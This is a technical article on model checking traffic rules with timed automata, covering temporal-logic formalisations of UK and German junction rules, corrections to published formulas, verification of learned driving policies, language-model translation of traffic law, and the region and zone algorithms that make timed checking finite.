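# Model checking traffic rules with timed automata, and applying the method to learned agents

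## Timed automata, traffic rules and learned policies

Model checking is an algorithmic test of whether every behaviour of a model satisfies a formula. The model is a mathematical description of a system and how it can change. The formula expresses a requirement, for instance that a vehicle never enters a junction while a pedestrian is crossing. For requirements that involve durations, the standard model is the timed automaton, a finite graph with clocks. Engineers have used timed automata since the 1990s for communication protocols and other systems where timing matters, and some researchers now use them for traffic rules.

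Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code, a typical example, requires a driver at a stop sign to stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap before moving off. In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) wrote this rule and two neighbouring ones as formulas, modelled the vehicle and the junction as timed automata, and used a model checker to check the automata against the formulas. They chose the time limits themselves rather than taking them from any Highway Code.

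In work of this kind, a person draws the vehicle's automaton, which contains every move the vehicle can make. An automated vehicle may instead choose its moves with a trained neural network, for which no such automaton exists. A model checker cannot test the rule "stop, wait for a safe gap, then enter" on the network alone, because the network lacks the explicit structure that a model checker explores in a timed automaton.

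### Locations, edges and clocks

*A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) introduced timed automata, which are finite automata with real-valued clocks. *Zone-based verification of timed automata* (Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues, 2022) still described them as the de facto model for verifying real-time systems.

A timed automaton has a finite set of locations, one of which is the starting location, a finite set of directed edges between locations, and a finite set of clocks. A clock is a variable that holds a non-negative real number. All clocks start at zero and increase at the same rate as time passes. An edge may reset some of the clocks to zero, so each clock shows the time since its last reset. Alur and Dill compare the clocks to stopwatches that one can start and check independently.

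An edge can have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold when the automaton takes the edge. A location can have an invariant, a condition on the clocks that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there. *A Tutorial on Uppaal* (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2004) defines a timed automaton as a tuple (L, l₀, C, A, E, I). L is the set of locations, l₀ the starting location, C the set of clocks and A the set of actions. E is the set of edges, each with an action, a guard and a set of clocks to reset, and I assigns an invariant to every location. Groups at Uppsala and Aalborg develop UPPAAL, the most widely used model checker for timed automata.

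Beginners easily confuse guards with invariants. A guard allows the automaton to take an edge but does not force it to. *Timed Automata*, by Bengtsson and Yi, points out that an automaton with only guards may stay in any location forever. An invariant forces the automaton to leave a location before the invariant stops holding. Behrmann and colleagues show the difference with a single location and a looping edge that resets the clock x. With the guard x ≥ 2 on the edge and the invariant x ≤ 3 on the location, the automaton must take the loop while x is between 2 and 3. If the modeller drops the invariant and writes 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 as the guard, the automaton may wait until x exceeds 3. The guard can then never hold again, so the automaton is stuck.

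Alur and Dill's original model had no invariants. They marked some locations as accepting and counted an infinite run as valid only if it met a condition on those locations. In the simplest version, the run had to visit at least one of them infinitely often. Invariants, which came later, are easier to read because they put the deadline on the location it concerns.

### Delay steps and action steps

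An automaton's possible next steps depend on both its location and its clocks, because the guards depend on the clocks. A state is therefore a pair (l, u), where l is the current location and u gives the current value of every clock. A state can change in two ways.

- In a delay step, time passes and the location stays the same: (l, u) becomes (l, u + d), where u + d adds the duration d to every clock. The invariant of l must hold throughout the delay, at every u + d′ with 0 ≤ d′ ≤ d.
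- In an action step, the automaton takes an edge and no time passes: (l, u) becomes (l′, u′). The values u must satisfy the guard, u′ equals u except that the edge's reset clocks are now zero, and u′ must satisfy the invariant of l′.

A run is a sequence of such steps from the starting location with all clocks at zero.

Since d can be any non-negative real number, even a small automaton has infinitely many states. Alur and Dill accepted this because a model that counts time in ticks, though easier to handle, needs a tick length fixed in advance, which limits how accurately it can represent a physical process. In one of their examples, two events a and b alternate forever, a occurs at whole-number times, and each gap between an a and the following b must be shorter than the gap before. Gaps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy these conditions, but no infinite run does if all times must be multiples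 of a fixed unit, however small. Model checkers handle the infinitely many states by grouping clock values into zones, which are sets described by bounds on clocks and on differences between clocks.

### Several automata together

A junction has more than one road user, so a model of it needs a network of timed automata running in parallel. The network's state consists of the current location of each automaton, the values of all clocks, and the values of any shared variables. A delay step advances every clock in the network by the same amount and must satisfy the invariants of all current locations.

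Automata in a network can synchronise over channels. Behrmann and colleagues use a lamp and its user as an example. The user's automaton has an edge labelled press!, and the lamp's automaton has press? edges. A press! edge and a press? edge can fire only together, in the same step, and only if both guards hold. The first press turns the lamp on at low brightness and resets a clock y. A second press makes the lamp bright if y < 5 and turns it off otherwise. Automata can also communicate through shared variables, which one automaton sets and another reads in its guards.

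UPPAAL adds committed locations for modeling actions that nothing may interrupt. According to UPPAAL's *Semantics*, time cannot pass while any automaton is in a committed location, and the next action step must involve an edge that leaves one.

### A vehicle and a pedestrian at a junction

A small network can express the stop-sign rule. It has a vehicle V with a clock x, a pedestrian P with a clock y, and a shared variable "free" that is true when nobody is on the crossing. V starts in Approach, P starts in Away, and "free" starts as true.

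| Automaton | Edge | Guard | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Approach to Stopped | none | x := 0 |
| V | Stopped to Entering | x ≥ 2 and free | none |
| V | Entering to Entered | none | none |
| P | Away to Crossing | none | y := 0, free := false |
| P | Crossing to Away | y ≥ 1 | free := true |

Two locations have invariants, x ≤ 5 for Stopped and y ≤ 4 for Crossing. Entering is committed, so V leaves it at once and P cannot move in between. The numbers are invented, as were the limits of Alves and colleagues, and can be read as seconds.

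The vehicle stops, waits at least 2 time units, and moves off when the crossing is free and at most 5 units have passed. A pedestrian may step out at any time and then needs between 1 and 4 units to cross. P then returns to Away and can start again, so one automaton represents a stream of pedestrians who cross one at a time.

In one possible run, V approaches for 3 units and stops, which sets x to 0. At x = 1.5 a pedestrian steps out, so y becomes 0 and "free" becomes false. At x = 2 V has waited long enough, but the guard also requires "free", so V stays where it is. At x = 3 the pedestrian has been on the road for 1.5 units and reaches the other side. "Free" becomes true again, and V moves to Entering and then to Entered, with no time elapsing between those two steps.

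In other runs, the vehicle may leave at 2 or at 4.9, and the pedestrian may never appear. The conditions can also conflict. If x reaches 5 while someone is still on the crossing, the invariant forbids further waiting and the guard forbids leaving.

### When the model satisfies a formula

A formula about the network concerns either all its runs or the existence of one. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* gives the exact conditions for the most common forms. "Always p" is true if and only if every reachable state satisfies p, where a state is reachable if some sequence of delay and action steps leads to it from the initial state. "Possibly p" is true if and only if at least one reachable state satisfies p. So "always p" is equivalent to "not possibly not-p". To test a safety rule, the checker searches for a reachable state that breaks it. If it finds one, the rule is false, and the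 checker can print the run that leads there as a counterexample. To prove the rule, the checker must search the entire state space.

The junction's central requirement is that in every reachable state where V is in Entering, x ≥ 2 and P is in Away. A reader can verify this by hand, because the only edge into Entering has the guard x ≥ 2 and free, "free" is true exactly when P is in Away, and no other step can occur before V leaves Entering.

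The argument also explains why the model needs the location Entering. The formula describes states, so the moment of entry must have its own state. UPPAAL evaluates the formula after every complete step, so it checks Entering even though V spends no time there. If Entering were an ordinary location, a pedestrian could step out while V was in it, and the formula would fail even though the vehicle had moved off on a clear road. The formula could not use Entered instead, because V stays there permanently while pedestrians come and go.

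The property "V eventually enters" is false on the same network. The Approach location has no invariant, so the vehicle may never reach the line. Both results apply to a real junction only as far as the model resembles it.

### What a trained policy lacks

A policy is a function from an agent's observations to its actions, and for a learned agent it is usually a neural network. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), which model-checks a trained policy for bridge maintenance, describes this with two functions. The observation function O maps a state s of the environment to an observation O(s), which is a list of numbers, and the policy π maps that observation to an action π(O(s)).

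The vehicle's observation might contain its speed, its distance from the line and whether anyone is on the crossing. It should also contain the time since the vehicle stopped, because Gross's policies are memoryless, meaning equal observations always produce equal actions. Without the waiting time, such a policy gives the same output at x = 0.1 as at x = 3 if nothing else in the observation has changed, so on an empty road the vehicle would either go at once or never go.

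The policy and its surroundings form a closed loop, in which each action changes the surroundings and so affects the next observation. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress that a policy therefore shapes the situations it will meet. Small errors can accumulate, and a policy that looks sound at each step may still lead to a violation many steps later.

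*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a transition system: states, actions, a transition relation, initial states, atomic propositions (basic yes-or-no statements such as "a pedestrian is crossing") and a labelling of each state with the propositions true in it. A timed automaton provides the states and the transition relation through its delay and action steps. A trained network provides the actions and a choice among them, but little more. Its inputs don't define a set of states, because it accepts any list of numbers of the right length, including lists that match no situation on any road. It also has no transition relation. Suppose the network outputs "wait" because someone is on the crossing. What the vehicle observes next depends on whether that person walks on, which the network's weights don't determine.

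An environment model supplies the missing parts. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes how to combine it with the policy in a medical setting. At each state the procedure visits, the policy picks an action, and the procedure adds every successor that the environment model gives a probability above zero for that action. It then continues from those successors. The result is the induced model, the transition system that remains when the policy makes every choice the environment model leaves to the agent. In Gross's notation, the probability of moving from s to s′ is Tr(s, π(O(s)), s′). Tr comes entirely from the environment model, and the policy only selects which of its entries apply.

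At the junction, the environment model could keep P unchanged, along with V's locations and the clock x, but not V's guard "x ≥ 2 and free" or the invariant x ≤ 5 on Stopped. Those conditions describe how the vehicle should behave, whereas a real vehicle can physically move off after half a second with someone in front of it. If the guard stayed in the model, it would block every early departure and the check would prove nothing about the network. The guard has to move from the model to the formula, and the checker then looks for a reachable state in which the policy has made the vehicle leave too soon.

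Some questions can be answered without an environment model, such as whether the network ever outputs "go" for any observation in a given set, for example all those with a pedestrian two metres ahead. Marzari and colleagues call such checks step-wise and consider them the most mature tools in the field, but note that they cannot reason about closed-loop execution. Step-wise checks cannot verify "The vehicle enters within 5 units of stopping", because its truth depends on a sequence of observations and on what pedestrians do in the meantime.

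The environment is the hardest part to model. Manganaris and colleagues call the assumption that a discrete model can faithfully represent the surroundings "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". The objection also applies to the hand-drawn pedestrian, who never hesitates or turns back. One advantage of a learned policy is that the network being checked can be the same one that will drive, whereas a hand-drawn vehicle automaton may differ from the software later written to match it.

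### The workflow in outline

1. Write the traffic rule as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for order and time, and state its time bounds and atomic propositions explicitly.
2. Model the vehicle and its surroundings as a network of timed automata.
3. Run a model checker on the network and the formula.
4. If the checker returns a counterexample, trace it step by step and correct the model, the formula or the vehicle's design.
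5. For a learned agent, put the policy in the place of the vehicle's automaton and join it to a model of the surroundings. Where no adequate model exists, work with bounds on the network's outputs, with evidence from observed runs, or with enforcement of the rule while the vehicle drives.

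## Writing a traffic rule as a temporal-logic formula

The first step is to translate a sentence from a highway code into a formula that a program can evaluate. Temporal logic uses the connectives of ordinary logic (∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not", → for "if … then") and adds operators that refer to other moments of a run.

### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as an endless sequence of states and ignores how long each state lasts. Three operators do most of the work:

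- □p, "always p", is true in a state if p is true there and in every later state.
- ♦p, "eventually p", is true in a state if p is true there or in some later state.
- p U q, "p until q", is true in a state if q is true there or in some later state, and p is true in every state before that one, counting from now.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true in the run's first state.

The until operator is easy to misread. "p until q" is false if q never becomes true, even if p always holds. It is true immediately if q already holds, whether or not p does. Many rules need the weaker form p W q, which is also true if p holds forever and q never becomes true.

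LTL cannot express "within five seconds". In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff give this as the reason LTL covers only a limited set of traffic rules. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds a time interval to each operator, so ♦[0,5] p means p becomes true within 5 time units. Signal temporal logic (STL) has the same intervals but replaces yes-or-no propositions with inequalities over measured quantities such as speed.

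| Logic | Driving example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | □(red → (¬enter U green)) | Whenever the light is red, the vehicle stays out of the junction until the light is green |
| MTL | □(stopped → ♦[0,5] enter) | Whenever the vehicle is stopped, it enters within 5 seconds |
| STL | □[0,60] (v ≤ 13.4) | For the next minute, the speed v never exceeds 13.4 metres per second, about 30 miles per hour |

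The choice of logic depends on what the engineer wants to check. LTL suits a finite model whose states carry propositions such as "red". MTL suits logs of time-stamped yes-or-no facts, and STL suits raw signals from sensors or simulators. STL also defines a number, called robustness, that measures how far a signal is from breaking the rule. For the speed limit in the table, robustness is 13.4 minus the highest speed in that minute, so a peak of 12.9 gives a margin of 0.5 and a peak of 14.4 gives −1.0. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) recommends such margins for laws that require a "sufficient" distance.

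The usual logic for timed automata is timed computation tree logic (TCTL), which adds "on all runs" and "on some run" to the time-bounded operators. UPPAAL accepts a simplified version that doesn't allow one temporal operator inside another. But its queries can include clocks, so a modeller can express a duration by comparing a clock with a number, as in the condition x ≥ 2 on the vehicle entering the junction.

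Alves and colleagues illustrate UPPAAL's syntax with the query A[] (AV.at_roadjunction imply AV.enter_roadjunction), which they read as "if the vehicle is at the junction, it will enter". But the query checks both conditions in the same state. If the two names stand for different locations of one automaton, the query can be true only if the vehicle never reaches the junction. Expressing "will" requires UPPAAL's leads-to operator, written -->, which they give as an alternative.

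### Rules 170, 171 and 172 as printed

The table gives Alves and colleagues' LTL formulas for the three junction rules, with the English text and proposition names shortened. "Gap" means that a safe gap exists, "cross" means that a road user is crossing the junction, and "watch" means that the vehicle is watching for road users.

| Rule | English text, condensed | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
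| 170, entering | Look all around, and don't cross or join a road without a safe gap | □((watch ∧ ¬cross ∧ gap) → ((gap ∧ ¬cross) U enter)) |
| 170, giving way | Watch for pedestrians crossing the road you are turning into, and give way if they have started | □((watch ∧ cross) → give-way) |
| 171 | At a stop sign with a solid white line, you MUST stop behind the line, then wait for a safe gap | stop-sign → □(stop U (gap ∧ (gap U enter))) |
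| 172 | You MUST give way to main-road traffic when emerging across broken white lines; there may also be a give-way sign or a triangle | □((on-road ∧ enter) ∧ ((broken-line ∨ give-way-sign) → give-way)) |

The Highway Code uses "MUST" for legal requirements and "should" for advice. The formulas treat both alike, because LTL describes what happens in a run and has no operators for duty or permission.

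The formula for rule 172 puts "is on the road and is entering" inside "always" and joins it to the rest with "and". It therefore requires the vehicle to be entering the junction at every moment, so a vehicle that is still approaching violates it in the first state of the run. The formula also requires the vehicle to give way at every moment while the sign is there, even if the main road is empty.

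Replacing the "and" with "if … then" gives □((on-road ∧ enter ∧ (broken-line ∨ give-way-sign)) → give-way). This is still awkward if giving way means holding back, since a vehicle can't enter and hold back at the same moment. A better correction uses a new proposition, "main-traffic", which is true when a vehicle on the main road is so close that entering would obstruct it:

□(((broken-line ∨ give-way-sign) ∧ main-traffic) → ¬enter)

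In the formula for rule 171, the stop-sign condition is outside "always", so it applies only to the first moment of the run. If the run begins on a road without a stop sign, the formula is true whatever the vehicle does at later junctions. If the sign is there at the start, everything after "always" must hold at every moment, including those after the vehicle has entered, so the vehicle must enter again and again forever.

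The formula also fails to make the vehicle stop. "Stop until q" is true immediately if q already holds, and here q means that there is a gap that lasts until the vehicle enters. On an empty road, a vehicle that never stops and keeps driving through junctions satisfies the formula. A corrected version needs a proposition "arrive", true at the moment the vehicle reaches the approach to a junction:

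□((arrive ∧ stop-sign) → (¬enter W (stop ∧ (¬enter W (enter ∧ gap)))))

After arriving at a stop sign, the vehicle must stay out of the intersection until it has stopped behind the line, and then stay out until it enters with a safe gap. The formula places no further constraints on the vehicle until it next arrives at a stop sign.

The entering formula for rule 170 requires the gap to last until the vehicle enters. Suppose the vehicle is standing at the line and watching, the crossing is clear, and the gap is safe. The condition before the arrow is true, so the gap must last. If a pedestrian steps out a second later, the formula is false, even though the vehicle has only waited. The example run in the previous section, in which a pedestrian appears 1.5 units after the vehicle stops, also violates the formula if the vehicle is watching and "gap" means that the crossing is free.

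In addition, both formulas for rule 170 have "watch" before the arrow, so they place no demands on a vehicle that never watches. It can enter while someone is crossing and satisfy both. The rule restricts the moment of entry, and a corrected formula can do the same:

□(enter → (watch ∧ gap ∧ ¬cross))

Testing the formulas on a few short runs, some legal and some illegal, makes the faults visible.

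| Run | Legal? | Printed formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and watches, a pedestrian steps out, waits, enters with a gap | yes | 170 (entering): false | true |
| Never watches, enters while a pedestrian is crossing | no | 170 (both): true | false |
| Stops once at a stop sign, waits for a gap, enters, drives away for good | yes | 171: false | true |
| Passes stop signs forever without stopping, always with a gap | no | 171: true | false |
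| Waits at a give-way sign for main-road traffic, then enters | yes | 172: false | true |

These criticisms are based on the printed text, and some of the faults may be slips. The plain-English description that Alves and colleagues give for rule 172 is a conditional, which suggests that the "and" is a mistake, but Schwammberger and Alves (2021) reprint the formula unchanged in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*. The English descriptions of rules 170 and 171 also require the gap to last until the vehicle enters, so that requirement looks intended. Alves and colleagues used the formulas as a guide for building their automata and wrote separate queries for UPPAAL, so the faults don't necessarily affect their verification results.

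A vehicle that never enters satisfies all three corrected formulas, so progress needs a separate formula, such as □(arrive → ♦enter), and an assumption that safe gaps keep occurring.

### German rules with time bounds

Two sets of German traffic rules written in MTL show how a formula can express durations and measured quantities. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues extracted rules from statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice, restated each rule precisely in ordinary language, defined its predicates, and then wrote the formula. The ordinary-language version lets lawyers check the interpretation without reading logic.

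The stop-sign rule in the intersection set is, with shortened names:

□((passing-line ∧ at-stop-sign ∧ ¬traffic-light) → O(□[0,3 s](line-in-front ∧ standstill)))

The operator O, "once", means that something was true at some moment up to now. The stop-sign rule uses O to require that a vehicle passing the stop line has earlier stood still in front of it for 3 seconds. "In front" means within 1 metre, and "standstill" means a speed within 0.1 metres per second of zero. The formula is evaluated when the vehicle crosses the line and depends only on what has happened up to then, so a pedestrian who steps out while the vehicle is waiting can't make the formula false. O has no time limit, so a stop at an earlier junction would also count. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each scenario contains only one intersection.

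They tested the rules on recorded traffic from two German intersections, where about 90% of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule. Violators mostly rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just past it. But most of the recorded vehicles never passed the stop sign, so they satisfied the formula automatically. If fewer than half of the vehicles passed the sign, more than a fifth of those broke the rule.

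The interstate study shows the same effect more strongly. Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated more than 2,500 vehicles and found 100% compliance with the rule on forming an emergency lane, because no situation requiring one ever arose. Compliance was lower for rules that did apply, at about 63% for safe distance and 78% for speed limits. About 37% of vehicles obeyed every rule tested.

In the interstate set, the printed definition of unnecessary braking has the opposite fault to rule 172. It has the form "if the acceleration is negative, then the braking is abrupt and has no good reason". A car that isn't braking satisfies this conditional, so it counts as braking unnecessarily. The definition should use "and" instead of "if … then". The software presumably used the intended version, since about 95% of vehicles complied in the evaluation.

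### What counts as a safe gap

The LTL formulas use "gap" as a proposition without defining it. Schwammberger and Alves define it in a spatial logic called Urban Spatial Logic for Traffic Rules (USL-TR). A USL-TR formula describes a snapshot of the road around one vehicle, E. The atom re(E) denotes the stretch of road that E occupies, "free" denotes empty road, and cs denotes road inside a crossing. The chop operator ⌢ joins adjacent stretches, so re(E) ⌢ free means there is free space directly ahead of E. The symbol ℓ denotes the length of a stretch.

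A safe gap for E is a free stretch at least as long as the vehicle:

sg(E) ≡ free ∧ ℓ ≥ size(E)

For a junction the gap must also be in the right place:

sg_I(E) ≡ ⟨(re(E) ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (sg(E) ∧ cs)⟩

Read from left to right, the formula describes E on a lane before the crossing, then some free lane, then a sufficiently long free stretch inside the crossing. The angle brackets mean that this pattern occurs somewhere in E's view. USL-TR has no operators for time, so Schwammberger and Alves place its formulas in the guards and invariants of timed automata, which supply the order of events.

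The definition is precise, but it covers only space that is free now. If a fast car is 20 metres from the crossing, the crossing still counts as free, but a driver would not call that a safe gap. For approaching traffic, the logic needs an additional check, in which E compares its planned path with the paths that other road users occupy or have claimed. The road model also simplifies pedestrians to points that are either present or absent, because it has no pavement for them to step from.

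*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) uses size(E) as a placeholder whose value depends on the road surface, the weather and the vehicle's brakes.

The German intersection rules instead define safety by the effect on others. Roughly, a vehicle in the area where two paths cross must not make the other driver brake harder than 1 metre per second squared, and the other vehicle must not reach the area within the next second. A vehicle that goes second must wait until half a second after the other has left. This definition covers the approaching car that the spatial definition misses, but it depends on future events, so a vehicle on the road has to predict whether it will hold, although a monitor can check it on a recording.

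### Vague words and missing numbers

Maierhofer and colleagues explain in the interstate study that legislators leave terms open instead of giving exact values because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which put rules for German dual carriageways into LTL, describes traffic rules as often fuzzy and open to interpretation. Some phrases don't specify when or where they apply, such as "Watch out for road users" in rule 170, which Schwammberger and Alves assume always applies at intersections.

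Someone has to choose the missing numbers, and the choice can matter more than the logic. The interstate rules define the safe distance between a following vehicle with speed v_k and a leading vehicle with speed v_p as

d = v_k² / (2|a_k|) − v_p² / (2|a_p|) + v_k · t

where a_k and a_p are the strongest braking of each vehicle and t is the follower's reaction time. The first term is the follower's braking distance, the second is the leader's, and the third is the distance the follower covers before it reacts. With the study's values of 10 and 10.5 metres per second squared and 0.3 seconds, two vehicles at 108 kilometres per hour need about 11 metres between them. The German rule of thumb that Manas and colleagues mention, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 54 metres at the same speed. A vehicle with 30 metres of space obeys one version and violates the other.

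The thresholds in a formula can be justified in several ways. The interstate study relied on court decisions and lawyers. Manas and colleagues describe a monitoring system that takes its thresholds from large sets of human driving data, such as the sideways movement in a lane change that typically disturbs others. They also report one formalisation that adds a 5% tolerance to speed limits to match how police enforce them. Thresholds from human data make the vehicle behave like other drivers, but they build common violations into the rule. In the interstate data, for instance, more than a third of drivers kept too little distance even by the lenient formula.

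### Exceptions and conflicting rules

Most traffic rules have exceptions, some of them unwritten. The simplest way to handle an exception is to add it to the rule's condition. For example, the interstate rule on safe distance applies only if no other vehicle has cut in during the last 3 seconds. This gives the follower time to restore the distance, so it isn't at fault for another vehicle's manoeuvre. The printed formula for rule 170 has no such clause.

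Two rules can also conflict. Traffic codes require vehicles to stop at a red light, but many also have a green arrow sign that permits a turn on red if there is enough space. Alves and Schwammberger use this example and propose running the automata for different rules in parallel in UPPAAL to search for conflicts, but they report no results.

LTL hides such a conflict, because it can't express "may". An engineer who writes only □(red → ¬enter) gets a formula that counts every lawful turn on the arrow as a violation. Making room for the exception requires rewriting the prohibition:

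□((red ∧ ¬(turning-right ∧ green-arrow ∧ has-stopped)) → ¬enter)

The "has-stopped" condition is easy to omit from a formula. The German green-arrow sign permits a right turn on red only after the vehicle has stopped. Maierhofer and colleagues exempt these turns from their red-light rule and rely on their rule on priority between vehicles instead. That rule forbids endangering traffic with the right of way but doesn't require a stop. None of the other printed intersection formulas requires one in this situation either.

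Adding exceptions one by one becomes hard to manage as the rules multiply. Defeasible logic keeps the rules separate and ranks them. A defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless a higher-ranked rule with the opposite conclusion also applies. For the arrow, rule A is "if the light is red, entering is forbidden", rule B is "if the light is red, an arrow is present and the vehicle has stopped, turning right is permitted", and B ranks above A. If the vehicle hasn't stopped, B doesn't apply and the prohibition stands. Schwammberger and Alves report that Bhuiyan and others encoded Queensland's overtaking rules this way, using defeasible deontic logic, which adds operators for duty and permission.

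Manas and colleagues describe another form of priority, the rulebook, which ranks whole rules by importance. When a vehicle can't satisfy all of them, it breaks the least important. The standard example is crossing a lane marking to avoid an obstacle. One proposal ranks ethical rules, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic law, and customs, such as merging in turn, below it.

Researchers disagree on whether one ranking can work in every situation. Alves and Schwammberger argue that priorities depend on the situation and can't be set globally. They also note that when a traffic light is broken or a sign is covered in graffiti, another rule must take over or the vehicle may wait forever. A fixed ranking is easier to verify because it can be written down in advance. To use situation-dependent priorities with a standard model checker, one has to write them as explicit conditions in the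 formula, which brings back the long lists of exceptions that the ranking was meant to avoid.

### Checking the formula against the legal text

A model checker takes the formula as given, so if the formula misstates the traffic rule, the checker verifies the wrong requirement. In *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply model checking to the rule itself. They write each rule twice, as an MTL formula and as a finite-state machine, and use a model checker to compare the two on every sequence of behaviour up to a set length. They also check the formula against properties the rule should have.

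Their main example is a Chinese rule against continuous lane changes. The law doesn't specify a time interval, so they prohibited a second change in the same direction within 10 seconds. Their state machine tracks whether the vehicle has recently moved left, recently moved right, or stayed in its lane long enough to reset the count. The vehicle may change left, then right, then left again, because the two left changes aren't consecutive.

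The first version of the formula prohibited any left change within 10 seconds of another. It gave a different result from the state machine on the left-right-left sequence and also failed a property written for that case. The corrected formula prohibits such a change only if there was no right change in between. With one state per second and 25 seconds of simulated driving, the checker found 16,666,625 states and no differences between the formula and the state machine.

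The comparison shows whether the two versions agree with each other, but a person must still judge whether either matches the law. If one team writes both versions, it can misread the law and build the same mistake into each. Wan and colleagues concede that the accuracy of the state machine can't be guaranteed, but argue that a state diagram is easier to compare with the legal text than a formula is. The lane-change error supports their argument, because the left-right-left sequence is much easier to see in a diagram than in the formula. The same kind of check would expose the faults in the printed junction formulas, because a state machine for a vehicle that stops once and then enters would disagree with the formulas for rules 171 and 172.

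The checker's time step also limits which violations it can detect. Wan and colleagues evaluate formulas at regular intervals, so they miss a vehicle that exceeds the speed limit only between two samples. Shorter intervals reduce the problem but take more computation.

### Translation by language models

Formalising a whole traffic code by hand is slow, so researchers have long tried to automate it. Some early translators accepted only controlled English with a fixed grammar, while others matched each sentence to a known pattern and filled in its parts. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), large language models are now the most common approach and outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks.

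TR2MTL, an early system for traffic law by Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), translates German rules and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into MTL. It gives a language model worked examples and prompts it to reason step by step. A review, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), reports an accuracy of 72.91% with GPT-4.

In a newer test on harder material, *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to translate twenty rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. The rules came from German court decisions on a single road marking, the solid white line. The prompt told the model to identify who must do what, describe the road scene and its unstated facts, map the scene to logic, and write the program with an explanation.

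This method produced 15 correct rules out of 20. Direct translation with 19 worked examples in the prompt produced 12, and translation from a controlled form of English produced 11. The gap of three rules between the best two methods is small for a sample of 20. The scene description still addresses a real difficulty, because the program needs facts that a traffic rule leaves unstated. For example, a ban on using the oncoming lane to overtake assumes that there are two lanes with opposite directions.

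The result doesn't transfer directly to timed rules, because the Prolog programs contain no temporal operators or time bounds. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, so 75% is a poor guide to what a current system could achieve.

Better language models would still not guarantee that a particular translation is right. In their survey, Manas and colleagues warn that language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or give inconsistent answers. They describe a safer alternative in which legal experts write rules in a restricted form of English and a conventional program converts them into MTL. The conversion is predictable, but the experts must still resolve every vague term and supply every number. A language model could also propose a formula, which a person would then use the checks of Wan and colleagues to test on legal and illegal runs before any vehicle model is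 involved.

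## How a model checker decides a timed property

Because clocks take real values, the junction network has infinitely many states, and a model checker could never finish visiting them one at a time. But most of these states differ in ways that do not affect what the automata can do next. The vehicle V's guard and invariant compare its clock x only with 2 and 5, so if nobody is crossing, V has the same options at x = 2.3 as at x = 2.4.

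### Regions

Alur and Dill turned this observation into a proof that the question is finite. Each clock has a ceiling, the largest number that any guard or invariant compares it with. In the junction network the ceiling is 5 for x and 4 for the pedestrian's clock y. Two sets of clock values belong to the same region if they meet three conditions:

- Each clock has the same whole-number part in both, or is above its ceiling in both.
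- Each clock that is not above its ceiling is a whole number in both or in neither.
- For any two clocks that are not above their ceilings, the fractional parts are in the same order in both.

The order of the fractional parts matters because it determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. At x = 2.3 and y = 0.6, y reaches 1 before x reaches 3, but at x = 2.6 and y = 0.3, x reaches 3 first.

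Two states with the same locations and region can take the same edges, perhaps after slightly different delays, and reach the same regions. A checker can therefore search a finite graph of locations and regions instead of the infinite state space.

The graph is finite but large. Two clocks with ceilings a and b have 6ab + 4a + 4b + 4 regions, which gives 28 for Alur and Dill's example with ceilings 2 and 1, and 160 for the junction. Measuring time in tenths of a second raises the junction's ceilings to 50 and 40 and the number of regions to 12,364, although the behaviour is the same. The number also grows quickly with extra clocks. Adding a second pedestrian with a separate clock raises the original 160 regions to 2,864, and adding a third raises them to 66,688. These figures are all for a single combination of locations.

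### Zones and matrices

Practical tools use zones, which are described by bounds and are usually much coarser than regions. If a pedestrian steps out while V is in Stopped, the zone is

x ≤ 5, y ≤ 4, 0 ≤ x − y ≤ 5

Both clocks advance at the same rate, so x − y stays constant as time passes. It equals the time V had waited when the pedestrian stepped out. This one zone covers 87 of the 160 regions.

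UPPAAL and similar tools store a zone as a difference-bound matrix. They add an artificial clock that is always 0, so that every bound has the form "row clock minus column clock is at most m". For the zone above, the matrix is:

| | 0 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **y** | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The 5 in row x, column 0 means x − 0 ≤ 5. The 0 in row y, column x means y − x ≤ 0, so the pedestrian stepped out no earlier than V stopped. A full implementation also records whether each bound is strict.

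Different matrices can describe the same zone, because some bounds follow from others. For example, x ≤ 5 and y ≥ 0 imply x − y ≤ 5. Tools therefore keep each matrix in canonical form, with every bound as tight as possible. Bengtsson and Yi explain computing this form as a shortest-path problem, in which clocks are points and bounds are distances between them.

The search needs four operations on these matrices:

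- **Delay** removes the upper bound on each clock and keeps the bounds on differences.
- **A guard or invariant** lowers one or more entries, after which the tool tightens the rest.
- **Reset** gives a clock the same bounds as the artificial clock 0.
- **The inclusion test** compares two canonical matrices entry by entry. One zone lies inside another if none of its entries is larger.

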